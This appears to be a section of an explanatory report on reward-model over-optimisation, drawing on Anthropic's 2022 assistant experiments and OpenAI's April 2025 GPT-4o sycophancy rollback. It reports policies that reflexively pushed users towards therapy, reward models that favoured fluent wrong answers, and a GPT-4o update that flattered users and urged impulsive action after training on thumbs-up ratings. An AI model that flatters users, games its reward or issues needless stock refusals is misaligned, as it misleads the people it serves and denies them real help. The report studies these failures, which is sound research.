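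The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first gave the policy higher scores than the second did. The gap was smaller with larger reward models. This gap is a sign of over-optimisation that can be measured without new human labels, but Bai and colleagues warn that the two reward models may make the same mistakes.

The KL penalty did little to constrain the policies. Its weight was 0.001, so it subtracted only 0.1 from the reward at a divergence of 100 nats, which the policies rarely exceeded.

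An earlier stage of the project produced a clear case of over-optimisation. Many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever users expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the comparisons about harm. They had asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses and choose the more harmful of the two, which moved each conversation towards worse behaviour. The reward model's training data therefore contained many bad responses but hardly any thoughtful refusals of harmful requests.

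The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, where there were few comparisons. Comparisons between two good refusals, which would have been near misses, might have taught the reward model to prefer a helpful explanation to a stock phrase. The researchers planned to collect these later. Meanwhile, they partly corrected the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, so the project doesn't show whether near misses would have worked.

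The reward models also tended to score confident errors too highly. In one test, a person asks how American presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant admits that it does not know, and in the worse one it gives a fluent account with several mistakes. The reward models gave the worse response a much higher score. They may have done so badly because Anthropic's researchers wrote both responses, whereas the training data contained only text from language models.

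To get more comparisons of good responses, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from their newest policies, and retrained the reward models and policies about once a week for five weeks. They deployed several policies at once because reinforcement learning tends to make a single policy's responses less varied. The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons of responses from the original model, 70% on those selected by best-of-N, and 67% on those from the trained policies. Choosing the better response became harder as the responses improved.

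An early test suggested that the fresh data helped, but the newer policy was also trained with about 20% more data and better settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test with equal amounts of data. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses and the other on about 15,000 comparisons of each of the three kinds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data, so the source of the comparisons mattered, as it did in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

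People still liked the trained policies less than the reward model predicted, but the researchers found that exploitation of the reward model explained only part of the gap. During training, the reward model scored one new response at the end of an existing conversation, while crowdworkers held whole conversations that the competing policies had helped write. When the reward model scored those real conversations instead, much of the gap disappeared.

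### What changed between the reward models

None of these projects isolates the effect of near misses. The closest comparisons also change something else, or measure something other than resistance to over-optimisation.

| Comparison | Intended difference | Other differences | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and final summary reward models | More comparisons, many from trained policies | Training settings, data cleaning | Human preference under best-of-N |
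| Summary labels with and without uncertain ones | Share of close calls | Amount of data | Reward model accuracy |
| InstructGPT pairs shuffled or kept together | How training used the pairs | Number of updates per response | Reward model accuracy and loss |
| Anthropic's original and mixed data | Which models wrote the responses | Quality of responses, closeness of pairs, labellers' experience | Crowdworkers' preference |

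The last comparison is the strongest because it keeps the amount of data and the training settings fixed and has people judge the results. But the mixed data included better responses as well as closer pairs, and some of the new responses probably exploited earlier reward models. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers may also have become better at the task during the project.

Anthropic's data also left out many of the closest comparisons. Crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, and the researchers discarded every comparison with the weakest preference, both from this data and from their human evaluations. The summarisation team found it better to keep uncertain labels, but it measured accuracy and not the resulting policy. Training the same policy against reward models built with and without the weak-preference comparisons, while keeping the total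 number of comparisons equal, would have tested the effect of near misses directly.

Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in a subset of the summary comparisons, but Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers for their writing ability and did not screen them for agreement. Discarding weak preferences may make more sense for Anthropic's noisier labels than for the summary comparisons.

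### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, caused a failure at a much larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

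OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data, weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the main signal. An honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings carry 30% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.69, but at 40% the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68.

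A user gives a thumbs-up to a single response without seeing another response to the same prompt, so the rating contains no preferred and rejected pair and cannot include a near miss. A user might give a thumbs-up to a flattering reply but prefer a more honest one if shown both. Ratings may also come mainly from people who feel strongly enough to click. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on both the summarisation project and InstructGPT, as calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

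Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

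The user trial was a weak check on the new reward. OpenAI says that its trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had just trained the model to earn the first kind of feedback. If users rate agreeable replies highly, the reward and the trial both favour sycophancy, and a larger sample would not have corrected this, as with the biased judge in the invented run.

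The testers who talked to the model at length noticed something that didn't show up in the numbers. There were only a few of them and their concern was vague, so it isn't clear that a stricter rule would have stopped this release without also stopping harmless ones. Still, their judgement was less closely tied to the reward than the trial's ratings were.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. It then restored the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The company also announced several changes to its procedure:

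- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when user trials look good.
- Tests for sycophancy are to become part of the review before release.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.

In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Most of the announced changes concern how OpenAI detects a bad policy. None adds sycophantic replies to the reward model's training data as rejected responses, which would be the direct way to use this failure as a source of exploit responses.

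### What outsiders can learn from a deployed model

The episode fits the definition of reward hacking if sycophantic replies earned more reward without being better. It is weaker evidence of over-optimisation, because OpenAI published no curves of reward and quality during training. The problem may have come from changing the reward rather than from training too long against it, and it is unclear whether a shorter run with the same reward would have produced acceptable replies.

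OpenAI also did not report a version of the update that left out only the user ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so those tests did not identify the cause. Restoring the old model doesn't identify it either, because that reversed all the changes at once.

The account is more informative about OpenAI's general practice in 2025. The company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, it tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in a single model. It trained the model first on examples of ideal responses, then with reinforcement learning on weighted signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the response.

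OpenAI does not say in the post how it chooses responses for people to compare, how often it retrains its reward models, or how it limits training against them. Bai and colleagues had published all three for their 2022 assistant, including the KL weight. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the reward model behind GPT-4o had been trained on near misses or exploit responses. If it had, the failure might mean that such data gave too little protection, or only that the new signal outweighed a reward model that was working well.
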